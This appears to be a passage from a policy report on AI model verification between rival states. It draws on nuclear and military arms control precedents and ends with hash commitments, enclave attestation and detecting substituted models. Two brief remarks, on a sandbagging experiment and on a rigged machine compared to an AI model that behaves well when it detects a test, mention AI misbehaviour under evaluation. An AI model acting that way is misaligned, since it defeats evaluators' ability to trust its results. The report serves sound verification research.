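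Ronald Reagan's administration distrusted seismic methods and wanted to use an on-site technique called CORRTEX. Technicians drill a hole about ten metres from the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. When the bomb explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and a recorder on the surface measures how fast the cable shortens. The faster the shock wave spreads through the rock, the larger the explosion. If technicians misjudge the distance between the bomb and the cable by one metre, their estimate of the explosion's size can be wrong by about 50 kilotons for a test near 150 kilotons.

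Specialists from both countries' weapons laboratories met in Geneva in 1987 to help the diplomats resolve the dispute, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. They decided to try both methods on real bombs. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests* reports that under that December's terms, each side could measure one or two explosions of 100 to 150 kilotons at the other's site, using whichever method it preferred.

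The first Joint Verification Experiment took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and the second at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan on 14 September. The preparations alone gave the American team new information. In the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*, an American says that the team had never seen Soviet yields before, and that the rock cores it brought home were its first Soviet geological data. The two governments had exchanged data on some of their past tests in June 1988, 12 years after the original treaty arrangements took effect.

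Each side protected its secrets mainly by limiting what the visitors measured. The cable recorded a shock wave in rock, from which the visitors could calculate the size of the explosion without examining the bomb. After the second test, the White House called CORRTEX effective and non-intrusive (Reagan Library, 1988). The American government also refused to publish the Soviet yields, although van der Vink and Paine say that Moscow had given permission. Both governments already had the figures, so this secrecy affected only outsiders, including scientists who wanted to use the yields to check the accuracy of seismic methods.

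The Nevada results embarrassed the Americans. According to press reports, CORRTEX measured their explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the legal limit, while distant Soviet seismic stations measured 140. The CORRTEX figures were within the method's stated 30 per cent margin of error. Neither government complained, and they later agreed on a new verification protocol that accepted on-site measurement. The Senate approved the treaty unanimously in September 1990, and it came into force that December.

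The experiments gave both governments the same measurements to argue from, but van der Vink and Paine think accuracy was never the main obstacle. They argue that the Reagan and Bush administrations exaggerated the uncertainty to put off a complete test ban. Paine worked for the NRDC, which had run the seismic stations and wanted such a ban. But a former Pentagon official on the other side of the debate made a similar claim in 1988, writing that opponents of further limits regarded "the inherent limitations of CORRTEX" as virtues. CORRTEX works only when the host prepares the site in advance, so it cannot detect a secret test.

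By 1988, the two governments also had little to lose by revealing the size of a single explosion. Both had had nearly two years to test larger weapons before the limit took effect in 1976. American laboratories used the time to collect the data they needed for their next generation of warheads, and assumed that the Soviets had done the same. The two countries then carried out almost 500 more tests while the treaty awaited ratification.

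AI negotiators may find the experiment's design more useful than its politics. Two governments that disagree about evaluation methods could run the sandbagging experiment on each other, using small models built for the purpose. That would show which methods work without exposing either country's best model.

### Inspectors at European military exercises

During the Cold War, an army could hide preparations for an attack by calling them an exercise. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, which 35 countries signed, asked governments to announce large exercises in advance. The Stockholm Document of 1986 turned this request into a much more demanding system, according to the history in the U.S. Department of State's *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1986).

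| Rule | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | 21 days, for more than 25,000 troops | 42 days, for at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks |
| Foreign observers | At the host's discretion | Compulsory above 17,000 troops |
| Very large exercises | No special rule | Banned above 40,000 troops unless the host announces them a year ahead |
| Soviet territory covered | Within 250 km of the border | As far east as the Ural Mountains |
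| Inspection on demand | None | Yes, with no right of refusal |

Eleven years separated the two agreements, and East-West relations were poor for much of that time. The process survived because the Helsinki agreement had provided for regular follow-up meetings. One of these, held in Madrid from 1980 to 1983, ended with instructions for the Stockholm conference to negotiate measures that were militarily significant and verifiable.

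In Stockholm, the Soviet Union and its allies spent the first 18 months arguing for general declarations, while NATO wanted specific measures. A summit between Reagan and Gorbachev in November 1985 gave the talks some momentum, but Moscow did not say it would accept inspections on its own territory until late summer 1986. The Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved* called this the first time Moscow had given a foreign power an automatic right to inspect conventional forces deep inside the Soviet Union. The negotiators could build on the smaller Helsinki measures, but a change in Soviet policy made the inspections possible.

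The inspections were too few to rule out a surprise attack. In a policy brief for the Toda Peace Institute, Lundin regards them as a breakthrough in principle and recalls that military establishments in several countries, not only in Moscow, had strongly resisted them. Schärli, who took part in the negotiations, looked at the reports on 18 inspections and found that there seemed to be a general will to follow the rules. However, there were rumours that some inspections had not kept to the spirit of the agreement.

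The first Vienna Document extended the system in 1990, and governments updated the document in 1992, 1994, 1999 and 2011. Under it, they exchange information about their armed forces every year and accept visits to check that information. The agreement now covers the 57 members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). It is politically binding but not a treaty.

The Vienna Document's decline began with a failure to keep it up to date. The German Federal Foreign Office's *The Vienna Document on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (2025) blames Russia for blocking every revision since 2016, including proposals from 34 countries in 2019. In January 2022, as Russian troops massed near Ukraine, Russia suspended inspections, citing the Covid-19 pandemic. It invaded the following month. Inspectors lost access when they most needed it, although the suspension was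 itself a warning.

The exchange of information then broke down on both sides. Ukraine stopped reporting after the invasion. Other countries stopped sending military data to Russia and Belarus, according to *The OSCE as a Yardstick for Multilateral Security* (Douglas, 2025). In March 2023 Russia confirmed that it would not supply data on its own forces. Its chief arms control delegate in Vienna called this a response to the Czech Republic's suspension of its commitments, according to Arms Control Today. Reciprocity, which had helped to keep the system going, also gave each side a reason to stop once the other had.

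Russia has shown little interest in reviving the OSCE's role. On 6 December 2026, the head of its delegation to the Vienna arms control talks questioned whether the OSCE should take part in any future arms control mechanism, the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported (*Russia Questions Whether OSCE Should Be Involved in Arms Control*, 2026).

The system still works where governments want it to. Douglas finds that inspections and visits take place every week elsewhere in the region, and that military advisers value the agreements more than politicians do. The rules lasted for decades and helped countries show that their intentions were peaceful. They were not meant to stop a government that had decided on war, and the trust they created did not survive a change in Russian policy.

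### The Trilateral Initiative

Satellites can observe at least part of an army exercise, but not the inside of a warhead. From 1996 to 2002, through the Trilateral Initiative, the United States, Russia and the IAEA looked for a way to check material from nuclear weapons without revealing how the weapons worked. This is the closest precedent for letting a rival examine an AI model but not copy it.

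The negotiators considered four depths of inspection, which Thomas Shea, who ran the IAEA's office for the project, sets out in Shea, in *The Trilateral Initiative*:

1. Inspect only material that no longer has any secret properties.
2. Inspect secret material, but don't try to prove that it came from a warhead.
3. Confirm that an item is a warhead, or a specific part of one.
4. Follow the warheads from the moment they leave their missiles.

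They chose level 2. Level 1 needed no new system, but governments would first have had to convert the material to an unclassified form, which could take decades. Level 3 raised much greater security concerns.

The specialists could not find an instrument that would measure the material freely without picking up anything secret, because the raw data from every known method could reveal something about a weapon's design. They decided instead to put the instruments behind an "information barrier". The equipment measures a sealed container and compares the result with an agreed threshold, and the inspector sees only whether the container passed or failed.

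There were three tests for plutonium. The first checked whether the container held any plutonium. The second checked whether the plutonium was weapons-grade, which the negotiators defined as at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240. The third checked whether its mass exceeded an agreed minimum. If the minimum were two kilograms, the inspector would learn that a container held more than two kilograms but not how much more.

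Inspectors also had to decide how many containers to check. The working group assumed that a country could gain a strategic advantage by diverting about 1 per cent of the monitored stock. Suppose 1 per cent of the containers in a very large store are fakes. The chance that a random sample of n includes at least one of them is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

For a 95 per cent chance, the inspectors need to check about 300 containers.

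Nobody fully solved the problem of trusting the equipment. The host insisted on building it at home and certifying that it leaked no secrets, so the inspectors had to make sure that it gave accurate results. They planned to test it with plutonium samples, some of which should pass and some fail. A rigged machine might measure the samples correctly but not the warhead parts, much as an AI model can behave well when it detects a test. *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* (Shea, 2001) describes this kind of authentication as still the IAEA's most challenging task.

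Some doubt would have remained even with perfect equipment. The Arms Control Association's *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* explains that inspectors can often recognise a fake warhead but may be unable to prove that a real one is genuine without opening it, which would reveal the design.

By November 2001 the two countries were close to agreeing on a model contract with the IAEA and had identified storage sites where inspections could start. In 2002 they declared the project a success and ended it. Each country could then negotiate its own agreement with the IAEA, but no inspections followed. Shea blames weak support from the new Bush and Putin administrations and the distraction of a separate plutonium agreement in 2000. Neither country broke a promise by submitting no material, because the project had set no target for the amount.

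Six years of technical cooperation had produced a method, but there was no political reason to use it. Shea and Rockwood (2015) argue in *Nuclear Disarmament* that the draft contract from that work could still serve as the basis for new agreements. In the nuclear testing dispute, by contrast, the experiments served a treaty that both governments had already signed. An AI access schedule would need similar technical preparation, but its drafters should agree in advance which models each side will open once the methods are ready.

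### Comparing 31 agreements

Individual cases cannot show whether governments usually inspect the most dangerous weapons most thoroughly. Wan, Miars and colleagues tried to find out in *Trust but Quantify*, which came out of a two-day workshop in April 2026. They used Uppsala University's database of arms control agreements and scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100, based on six features of their verification rules.

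Wan and colleagues give a weight of 2.0 each to the number of verification mechanisms and the depth of inspectors' access. They give 1.5 each to whether inspections happen automatically and how many phases of a weapon's life they cover. They give less weight to whether the inspectors are independent and to each country's right to watch with its own satellites and sensors.

| Agreement | What it covers | Score |
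|---|---|---|
| START I | US and Soviet strategic nuclear weapons | 58.69 |
| New START | US and Russian strategic nuclear weapons | 56.84 |
| INF Treaty | US and Soviet ground-launched missiles of intermediate range | 53.74 |
| JCPOA | Iran's nuclear programme | 48.82 |
| Open Skies Treaty | Unarmed observation flights | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Biological weapons | 18.82 |
| Antarctic Treaty | Military activity in Antarctica | 17.35 |
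| Seabed Treaty | Nuclear weapons on the ocean floor | 13.82 |

Agreements on high-risk weapons score about 14 points more on average than those on low-risk ones, but there are large exceptions. Biological weapons could kill enormous numbers of people, yet the convention that bans them has almost no verification. Observation flights are low-risk but score above the high-risk average. Wan and colleagues conclude that political conditions explain these exceptions better than danger does. The highest scores went mostly to agreements between Washington and Moscow, where both sides had equal incentive to demand strict inspection and equal ability to insist on it, a condition Wan and colleagues call political symmetry.

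Symmetry is a plausible explanation, and it fits Argentina and Brazil, which were at a similar technical level when they opened their plants. But Wan and colleagues inferred it from the pattern of scores, since symmetry is not one of the six features in the index. The agreement with Iran counts against it, because that deal has the fourth-highest score even though its inspections applied to only one side. The Trilateral Initiative had two well-matched nuclear powers and led to no inspections, so symmetry is not enough by itself.

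Treaty rankings also depend on the index's weights. For example, one invented treaty might score 80 for its number of mechanisms and 40 for automatic inspections, while another scores 50 and 75. The first leads by 62.9 to 60.7 with the Uppsala weights of 2.0 and 1.5, but the second leads by 62.5 to 60 with equal weights. Wan and colleagues let users change the weights in an online tool, so readers can see which rankings are sensitive to them. START I and the Seabed Treaty would stay in the same order under almost any reasonable weights, but START I and New START are less than two points apart and might switch places.

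No choice of weights can fix the limits of the sample, which has only 31 agreements, some of them not independent of each other. The same two rivals negotiated the three highest-scoring agreements, and New START's drafters could borrow from START I. The sample also leaves out failed negotiations, so the index cannot show what makes rivals refuse inspection altogether. Because the index scores written rules, a high score doesn't prove that inspectors caught cheating or that anyone trusted the results.

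For AI, Wan and colleagues expect governments to rely on reporting duties and inspections triggered by particular events. They think deep access to models and training data would be much harder to introduce and justify. Yet they conclude that depth of access and automatic triggers matter most where cheating is likely. Two rivals could agree on many shallow measures, score respectably on the number of mechanisms, and still learn little about each other's models.

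## Did nuclear deals traded step for step hold?

Under the 2015 nuclear agreement, Iran accepted limits and inspections, and other governments lifted sanctions in return but were not inspected themselves. North Korea had already made two similar deals, in 1994 and in the 2000s, giving up plutonium production in exchange for fuel and diplomatic concessions. The early stages of the three deals mostly held, some for years, but none of the deals reached its final stage.

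### North Korea's freeze, 1994–2003

North Korea had a reactor at Yongbyon that produced plutonium, which can fuel a bomb, and a plant to extract it. In 1992 IAEA inspectors found signs that the country had extracted plutonium more often than it admitted. They asked to visit two sites that might hold waste from the extraction, and North Korea refused. An American estimate of November 1993 suggested that North Korea might already have enough plutonium for one or two bombs. US national laboratories later questioned whether it had enough for even one, according to 38 North's *Lessons from the Unhappy History of Verification in North Korea* (2018), but the estimate complicated diplomacy for years.

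The Agreed Framework, which the two countries signed in October 1994, stopped further production first and postponed the question of the past. As Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-North Korea Nuclear Accord of October 1994* explains, North Korea would freeze its existing programme but only "eventually" let inspectors account for all its nuclear material. The steps ran roughly in this order:

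| North Korea | United States and its partners |
|---|---|
| Freezes the Yongbyon plants under IAEA monitoring | Supply 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year |
| Lets routine inspections resume at other sites | Sign a contract for two modern power reactors and start building |
| Accepts full inspection, including of its past plutonium production | Deliver the key nuclear parts for the first reactor |
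| Dismantles the old plants | Finish both reactors |

The American side of the bargain depended on a president's promise. In *Letter of Assurances in Connection with the Agreed Framework*, Clinton (1994) promised to use "the full powers of my office" to arrange the new reactors. His promise could not commit Congress, and less than three weeks later Republicans, many of them hostile to the deal, won control of it. Fuel often arrived late. The first reactor was due by 2003, but builders did not pour the first concrete until August 2002.

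The freeze held for eight years. Inspectors stayed at Yongbyon, and North Korea produced no plutonium there. But the postponed inspection became harder to arrange as construction of the reactors fell behind schedule. The IAEA expected to need three or four years to account for the plutonium North Korea had made before the freeze, and wanted to start early. North Korea answered that it owed full inspection only once much of the first reactor was complete. The agreement's wording supported this position, but following it exactly would have stalled a half-built reactor for years while the inspectors worked.

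The freeze also left out uranium enrichment. North Korea had promised South Korea in 1992 not to enrich any uranium, but the monitors at Yongbyon had no way to check. In October 2002 American officials accused it of running a secret enrichment programme and said its diplomats had admitted as much, which North Korea denied. The countries supplying the fuel oil stopped shipments in November. In December North Korea removed the IAEA's seals and cameras and expelled the inspectors, and in January 2003 it announced it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which it had renounced nuclear weapons. American officials may have overestimated how far the enrichment had got by 2002, but North Korea did pursue it. In 2010 it showed a visiting American scientist a hall that its engineers said contained 2,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium.

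### "Action for action", 2005–2008

North Korea tried again with the United States, China, Japan, Russia and South Korea in the Six-Party Talks. The US State Department's *Joint Statement of the Fourth Round of the Six-Party Talks* (2005) commits the six countries to proceed in phases, on the principle of "commitment for commitment, action for action". The principle gave them no way to decide which actions were equal. North Korea tested its first nuclear bomb a year later, and the parties agreed on the first exchange only in 2007, when North Korea shut down its Yongbyon nuclear complex in return for an initial delivery of fuel oil.

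In October 2007 they agreed on a second phase, in which North Korea would disable the reactor, the reprocessing plant and a fuel fabrication plant in return for 900,000 tons of fuel oil. It would also provide "a complete and correct declaration" of all its nuclear programmes. *The Torturous Dilemma* (US-Korea Institute, 2010) describes the American promises as far vaguer. Washington agreed to "begin the process of" taking North Korea off its list of states that sponsor terrorism, and to lift some trade sanctions in parallel with North Korea's actions. A disabled plant is slow and expensive to restart, but the owner keeps it. Dismantling would come later, and North Korea's view was that verification would too.

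On 26 June 2008 North Korea delivered a declaration of its activities at Yongbyon. Arms Control Association's *Verification Dispute Stalls NK Nuclear Talks* reports that President George W. Bush certified the same day that North Korea met the conditions for removal from the terrorism list, which started a waiting period set by law. The next day North Korea blew up the reactor's cooling tower in front of television cameras. But in August the State Department said it would not complete the removal without "a strong verification regime". In June, Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice had openly acknowledged that Washington was moving verification up from the third phase to the second.

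The American reason was sound, because nobody could tell from a declaration alone whether it was complete. But North Korea could also fairly say that it had done what the second phase required and had not received its reward. It barred monitors from the main Yongbyon plants and began restoring its ability to separate plutonium. Washington took it off the list on 11 October, after American negotiators returned from Pyongyang with an understanding on verification. According to the US State Department (2008), North Korea had accepted sampling and forensic work, and visits to undeclared sites "based on mutual consent". North Korea could therefore refuse visits to the places where it might have hidden something.

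The United States, Japan and South Korea then wanted the sampling rules in writing. Arms Control Today reported that North Korea again insisted at a meeting in Beijing that December that verification was a "third phase" step. The meeting ended on 11 December without a protocol, and the six countries never held another round. Inspectors left in April 2009, and North Korea tested a second bomb in May.

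### Iran's interim deal

Iran and six powers (the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China) began with a temporary deal in November 2013. The Arms Control Association's *Text of the Joint Plan of Action* sets out a six-month first step, renewable only if both sides agreed. Iran would stop enriching uranium above 5 per cent and get rid of its stock of uranium gas enriched to 20 per cent, which was most of the way to weapons grade. It would install no more centrifuges and give inspectors daily access to its two enrichment plants. In return, the United States and the European Union suspended sanctions, including those on petrochemicals and precious metals, and gave Iran access to some of its frozen money.

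Suspended sanctions are easy to restore, but it is hard to recover money Iran has spent or uranium it has diluted. The negotiators split both the payments and the dilution into instalments, in line with Schelling's argument for small contributions. The Belfer Center describes a schedule in which Iran would dilute half of its 20 per cent enriched uranium within three months, convert the rest to a less usable form within six, and receive $4.2 billion in stages over the same six months. According to RFE/RL, the first $550 million depended on the IAEA confirming that Iran was keeping its commitments. If Iran had broken the deal after that payment, it would have gained about 13 per cent of the money.

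The interim deal with Iran worked. John Kerry, the US secretary of state, said in November 2014 that both sides had carried out their commitments. They extended the deal several times until they agreed on a permanent one. The interim deal postponed the hardest questions, including how much uranium Iran could enrich and for how long. But the delay was short, and Iran's programme mostly stood still under daily inspection during the talks.

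### The 2015 agreement and its dates

The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), concluded in July 2015, gave each stage a date or a test. EEAS's *Annex V*, the agreement's implementation plan, puts the main steps in this sequence:

| Stage | What Iran does | What the others do |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption Day, October 2015 | Prepares for the new limits and for wider inspections | Pass the legal measures for lifting sanctions, to take effect later |
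| Implementation Day, January 2016 | Completes the main cuts to its programme, with IAEA confirmation | Lift or suspend most nuclear sanctions at the same moment |
| Transition Day, by October 2023 | Asks parliament to ratify the wider inspection powers | Lift more sanctions; the US administration asks Congress to repeal its sanctions laws |
| Termination Day, October 2025 | Leaves the Security Council's agenda | End the remaining UN measures and EU sanctions |

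The 2015 Iran nuclear deal used Implementation Day to solve the problem of who goes first. Iran had to remove thousands of centrifuges and most of its enriched uranium before it got any sanctions relief, but the other parties had already written the legal orders granting that relief. The orders took effect once the IAEA reported that Iran had taken the required steps, so neither Iran nor the United States had to rely on the other to judge whether Iran had done enough.

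The deal left the permanent concessions until much later. On Implementation Day the United States only waived the sanctions that Congress had written into law, and the administration would not ask Congress to repeal them until Transition Day, two presidential elections away. Iran applied the wider inspection powers provisionally and also left ratification until then. Both sides could still back out, but the United States could do so more quickly. In May 2018 President Trump announced that the United States was leaving the deal and would restore its sanctions, while the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was within the limits.

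Iran stayed within the deal's limits for another year. On 8 May 2019, its Supreme National Security Council announced that it would no longer respect the caps on its stocks of enriched uranium and heavy water. It gave the remaining members 60 days to restore Iran's access to banking and oil sales. If they did not, Iran would also drop the limits on enrichment and stop modifying its reactor at Arak. "We won't let the U.S. turn it into a win-lose situation," President Hassan Rouhani told the cabinet, according to Crisis Group. Iran promised to resume its commitments "to the same extent" if the other members met its demands, Trend reported.

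These announced reductions worked like an access schedule in reverse, with a warning and a deadline before each new step. Iran had taken five steps by January 2020. They failed to bring back the oil sales and banking because they put pressure on European governments, which could not restore either. Those governments wanted to save the deal, but most European companies would not risk American penalties to trade with Iran. Iran's offer to reverse every step also lost value over time, because even if it diluted its uranium, its engineers would keep what they had learned from running more advanced centrifuges. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the wider inspection powers, and two months later it began enriching to 60 per cent.

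### How the snapback clause worked

The 2015 negotiators had expected Iran to be the one that cheated. A normal Security Council resolution needs nine of the 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member, so Russia or China could have blocked any new UN sanctions. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015) gets around this by changing the question put to the vote:

1. A member of the agreement notifies the Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance".
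2. Within 30 days the Council must vote on a resolution to continue the sanctions relief. If nobody has proposed one after ten days, the Council's president has to.
3. If the resolution fails, the old sanctions return automatically after the thirtieth day.
4. The complaining government can stop the process before then by reporting that the problem is resolved.

Under the Iran nuclear deal, a complaint could lead to a Security Council vote on whether to continue sanctions relief. The United States, Britain or France could veto the relief and bring the old sanctions back. Russia and China could veto new sanctions, but they could not use their vetoes to stop the old ones from returning. The complaint needed no court ruling or finding by inspectors. Iran stated in advance that it would treat any return of sanctions as grounds to stop meeting its own commitments.

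The United States was the first to try to use the clause, in August 2020, two years after it had left the agreement. Thirteen of the Security Council's 15 members refused to recognise its right to do so, and the UN Secretary-General declined to act. The attempt failed because the clause did not specify whether a state that had left the agreement could still use it.

On 28 August 2025, Britain, France and Germany made a second attempt to restore UN sanctions on Iran. They had to act before the clause allowing this expired on Termination Day, in mid-October. They offered to extend the deadline if Iran restored cooperation with inspectors, addressed their concerns about its enriched uranium and returned to serious negotiations, but judged that Iran had not met these conditions. On 19 September a resolution to continue the sanctions relief won four votes, with nine against and two abstentions,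 according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. That was too few to pass even without a veto. A Russian and Chinese proposal for more time failed a week later, and the sanctions returned on 27 September.

The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program and UN Sanctions Reimposition* (2026) reports that China, Iran and Russia told the Council that the three European states had themselves failed to keep the agreement and so had no right to use the clause. They regard Resolution 2231 as expired. No single government could block the clause's legal effect, but Russia and China could still reject it. The clause restored only the sanctions and gave inspectors no new access to Iran.

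### Where inspection of Iran stands in 2026

Inspectors had lost most of their access before the sanctions returned. On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. The agency planned to inspect it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that morning, and the United States later joined in. Iran has kept inspectors out of the bombed sites since then. The IAEA (2025) said inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites by November 2025.

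A second war began on 28 February 2026. A ceasefire in April and a memorandum in June started another attempt at staged exchange. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) reports that the memorandum's draft text required Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium and the United States to waive sanctions without permanently ending them. Within days the two governments disagreed about the terms. Vice-President JD Vance said inspectors would return, while Iran said it would deal with the IAEA only under its existing obligations and its own laws. The Week's *Nuclear inspections, frozen assets, Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reports that Washington tied the release of Iranian money to future commitments, but Tehran said it had already received some of the money. The 60-day period for reaching a final agreement ended on 17 August without one.

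Murphy reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) that the IAEA inspected only the undamaged Bushehr power station in the quarter before November 2026. The agency has not been able to verify Iran's highly enriched uranium for about a year and a half, and it doesn't know exactly where the new Isfahan plant is. It has noticed regular traffic at the entrance to tunnels where it believes Iran keeps some of the uranium. On 13 November it urged Iran to take "incremental steps" towards inspection. Iran's ambassador to the agency replied that blaming Iran for the disruption reverses cause and effect, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026).

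New talks do not look close. Trump said in November that the United States did not need a deal, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026). Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026) reported in early December that Iran's foreign minister had told an interviewer Washington could earn trust by meeting seven demands or by starting with smaller confidence-building measures.

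### Why the deals broke down

The best explanation for the North Korean failures is that the deals postponed hard questions. Both times, the two sides kept the early terms reasonably well and then fought over when full inspection was due. 38 North calls the collapse of the Six-Party process "at heart a dispute over verification". Iran's interim deal also postponed hard questions, but it succeeded. Delay seems to do the most damage when it has no fixed end and the hidden activity can continue in the meantime, as North Korea's uranium work could.

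The usual rival explanation is bad faith. Heritage Foundation's *North Korea Denuclearization Requires Rigorous Verification System* argues that North Korea exploited vague agreements to defer compliance, and recommends withholding some benefits until it complied fully. But the vague wording helped Washington too. North Korea's uranium programme supports the charge of bad faith, but it doesn't show whether North Korea meant to cheat from the start or wanted a fallback because the deal was running late. Iranian bad faith cannot explain the first break in the Iran deal, since the United States left while Iran was still complying.

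A change of government fits that break much better. Trump had campaigned against the agreement. He objected that its limits would expire and that it did not cover missiles. Clinton's promises to North Korea also passed to a more sceptical successor. *The Domestic Politics of Implementation* (Aoki 2018) considers domestic politics as an explanation for both North Korean breakdowns. That explanation is less convincing for 2008, because Bush was still in office and had pushed the deal through over objections from his own party. North Korea may have preferred to wait for Barack Obama, however.

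Unequal speeds of reversal made every one of these quarrels worse:

| Concession | How fast the giver could take it back |
|---|---|
| Fuel oil for North Korea | The next shipment at once; oil already burned, never |
| The freeze at Yongbyon | About two months from expelling inspectors to restarting the reactor |
| Disabling the Yongbyon plants | Several months to a year |
| US sanctions waivers for Iran | One presidential decision, with up to 180 days for companies to wind down |
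| Iran's cuts in enrichment and uranium stocks | Days to enrich to a higher level; years to rebuild the stock |

A government that can quickly take back its concession risks little by leaving a deal, and its partner knows this. After the United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, it restored full sanctions within six months, while Iran needed years to rebuild its programme. Trump wanted to leave anyway, so this speed did not cause the withdrawal, but it meant that the United States risked little by leaving.

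### What carries over to AI access

In an access schedule, both sides would trade the same kind of thing, such as twenty days of queries for twenty days of queries. This would avoid a problem found in all the nuclear deals, where negotiators had to decide how much fuel oil a disabled reactor was worth, or how much frozen money to release for a tonne of diluted uranium. The trade is only roughly equal when one model is stronger or already public, but negotiators would be arguing over a much smaller difference.

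Mutual access would also be more evenly reversible, since either government could close its connection within minutes of the other doing so, and neither would have to rebuild anything. But neither could take back what the other had already learned, any more than the burned oil could be recovered, so the instalments of 2014 are a better model for queries than the suspended sanctions.

The simultaneous start used on Implementation Day would also work for AI. Both governments could approve the visitors, issue any export licences and prepare the machines in advance, then open access at the same moment. However, they would have no impartial inspector whose confirmation could trigger the start. The IAEA already had decades of experience and a legal right to inspect Iran. Until a comparable agency exists for AI models, each government would have to judge its rival's compliance itself.

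The penalties in the nuclear deals would work poorly in an AI access schedule. North Korea needed the fuel and Iran needed the oil revenue, whereas the only penalty built into an access schedule is losing access to the rival's model. That would hardly worry Washington if it could download China's best models anyway. Two AI rivals also couldn't copy the snapback clause directly, because it revived old UN sanctions, and there are none on the United States or China to revive. They could still adopt its principle that a concession ends unless someone acts to continue it. The interim deal with Iran applied that principle more simply, by lapsing every six months unless both sides renewed it.

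American promises in an access schedule would be as fragile as they were in the nuclear deals, because the schedule would probably rest on export licences and executive decisions, which a new president can cancel as easily as Trump ended the waivers. Leaving the step that one side most wants until after the next election would therefore be unwise.

The dispute over sampling in North Korea offers the most direct lesson for the first step. Washington accepted a declaration and made some concessions in return before trying to agree on how to check it. Two AI rivals would repeat the mistake if they began querying each other's models before agreeing on how to confirm that the models were the real ones. That agreement needs to cover which tests the visitors may run and what the host must do if a result looks wrong.

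## How could each side check that a step was honoured?

Before each step begins, the rival states would need to agree on how to check three things: that the host supplied the model it actually uses, that the visiting evaluators used their access only for the agreed tests, and that the two sides' offers were comparable. Engineers have made the most progress on the first check. The second is harder because the host wants to record the evaluators' questions, while the evaluators want to keep them secret. The third is partly a political judgement.

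### Committing to a model

A host can commit to a model in advance by publishing a hash of the model file. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, usually of 256 bits. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single weight gives a completely different one. Nobody can recover the file from the string, and there is no known way to make two different files with the same string. For a trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter, the host would publish 32 bytes to identify a one-terabyte file.

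The code that runs the model and the system prompt also affect its answers, so the host should include them:

c = H(r ‖ weights ‖ code ‖ system prompt)

Here H is the hash function, ‖ joins files end to end, and r is a random number the host keeps secret. Without r, a visitor who already had the weights and code, as might happen with an open Chinese model, could guess the system prompt and check each guess against c. To prove later that it has supplied the right model, the host gives the files and r to a machine that both sides trust, which recalculates c. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) calls this a cryptographic commitment, which shows that two pieces of data are identical without revealing either.

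A commitment by itself proves only that the host has not swapped the files since it published c. The host could commit to a weak model and keep its best one elsewhere. But if it commits before learning which tests the visitors will run, it cannot choose a model to suit those tests.

### Tying answers to the commitment

The visitor also needs evidence that its answers come from the committed model. Attestation can supply this if the model runs in an enclave, a protected part of a computer that encrypts its memory so that even the machine's operator cannot read it. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain the process, which runs roughly as follows:

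1. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip and publishes a certificate that lets anyone recognise that chip's signature.
2. As the machine starts, each layer of software hashes the next one before handing over control.
3. The visitor sends a new random number. The chip signs a report containing that number and all the hashes, so the host cannot reuse an old report.
4. The visitor compares the hashes with those of software that it, or someone it trusts, has rebuilt from the published source code.
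5. If everything matches, the visitor sends its tests through an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave.

This identifies the software, but a visitor also wants to identify the model. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, describe an enclave that hashes the model, the test code and the test questions, runs the test, and signs a statement tying all of them to the result. When the developer later puts the model into service, another enclave checks its hash and will not run a different one. Each answer then comes with a signed record:

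Sign(H(M), p, x, R)

In this record, M is the model, p the question, x the answer and R the earlier test result. Anyone who has the record can confirm that the answer came from the model that took the test. The protocol also allows for quantised models, which are compressed copies with less precise weights. A copy has a different hash from the original, so an enclave makes the copy and signs a statement linking the two hashes.

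Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype with a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, and ran 500 prompts from each of three standard tests. The model produced 1.84 tokens a second in their enclave, which used ordinary processors, compared with 202 on a graphics chip (GPU) without an enclave. At the slower speed, 5,000 answers of 2,000 tokens each would take about nine weeks. Enclaves that include a GPU remove most of this delay, and Trask and colleagues cite a slowdown of less than 5 per cent.

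The signed records help only if they come from the service the visitor cares about. This is easy to check for a public service, because a visiting evaluator can connect as an ordinary customer and check the record. If Washington wanted to know which model Chinese ministries use, the ministries would have to run it in enclaves and show the Americans the records. Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that an agreement could require deployed models to run this way. They also suggest rerunning parts of a model's training and comparing hashes, which would show that the weights came from the training run the host had declared.

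### Comparing answers with the deployed service

Without attestation, a visitor can catch crude substitutions by putting the same questions to the supplied model and to the public service and comparing the answers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) investigated companies that resell access to well-known models and found one that appeared to supply Qwen2.5-7B, a small Chinese model, under the name of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. On GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, the substitute scored 43 per cent and the real model 45. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, the substitute scored 3 per cent and the real model 14. A visitor who used only the science test might not have noticed the swap.

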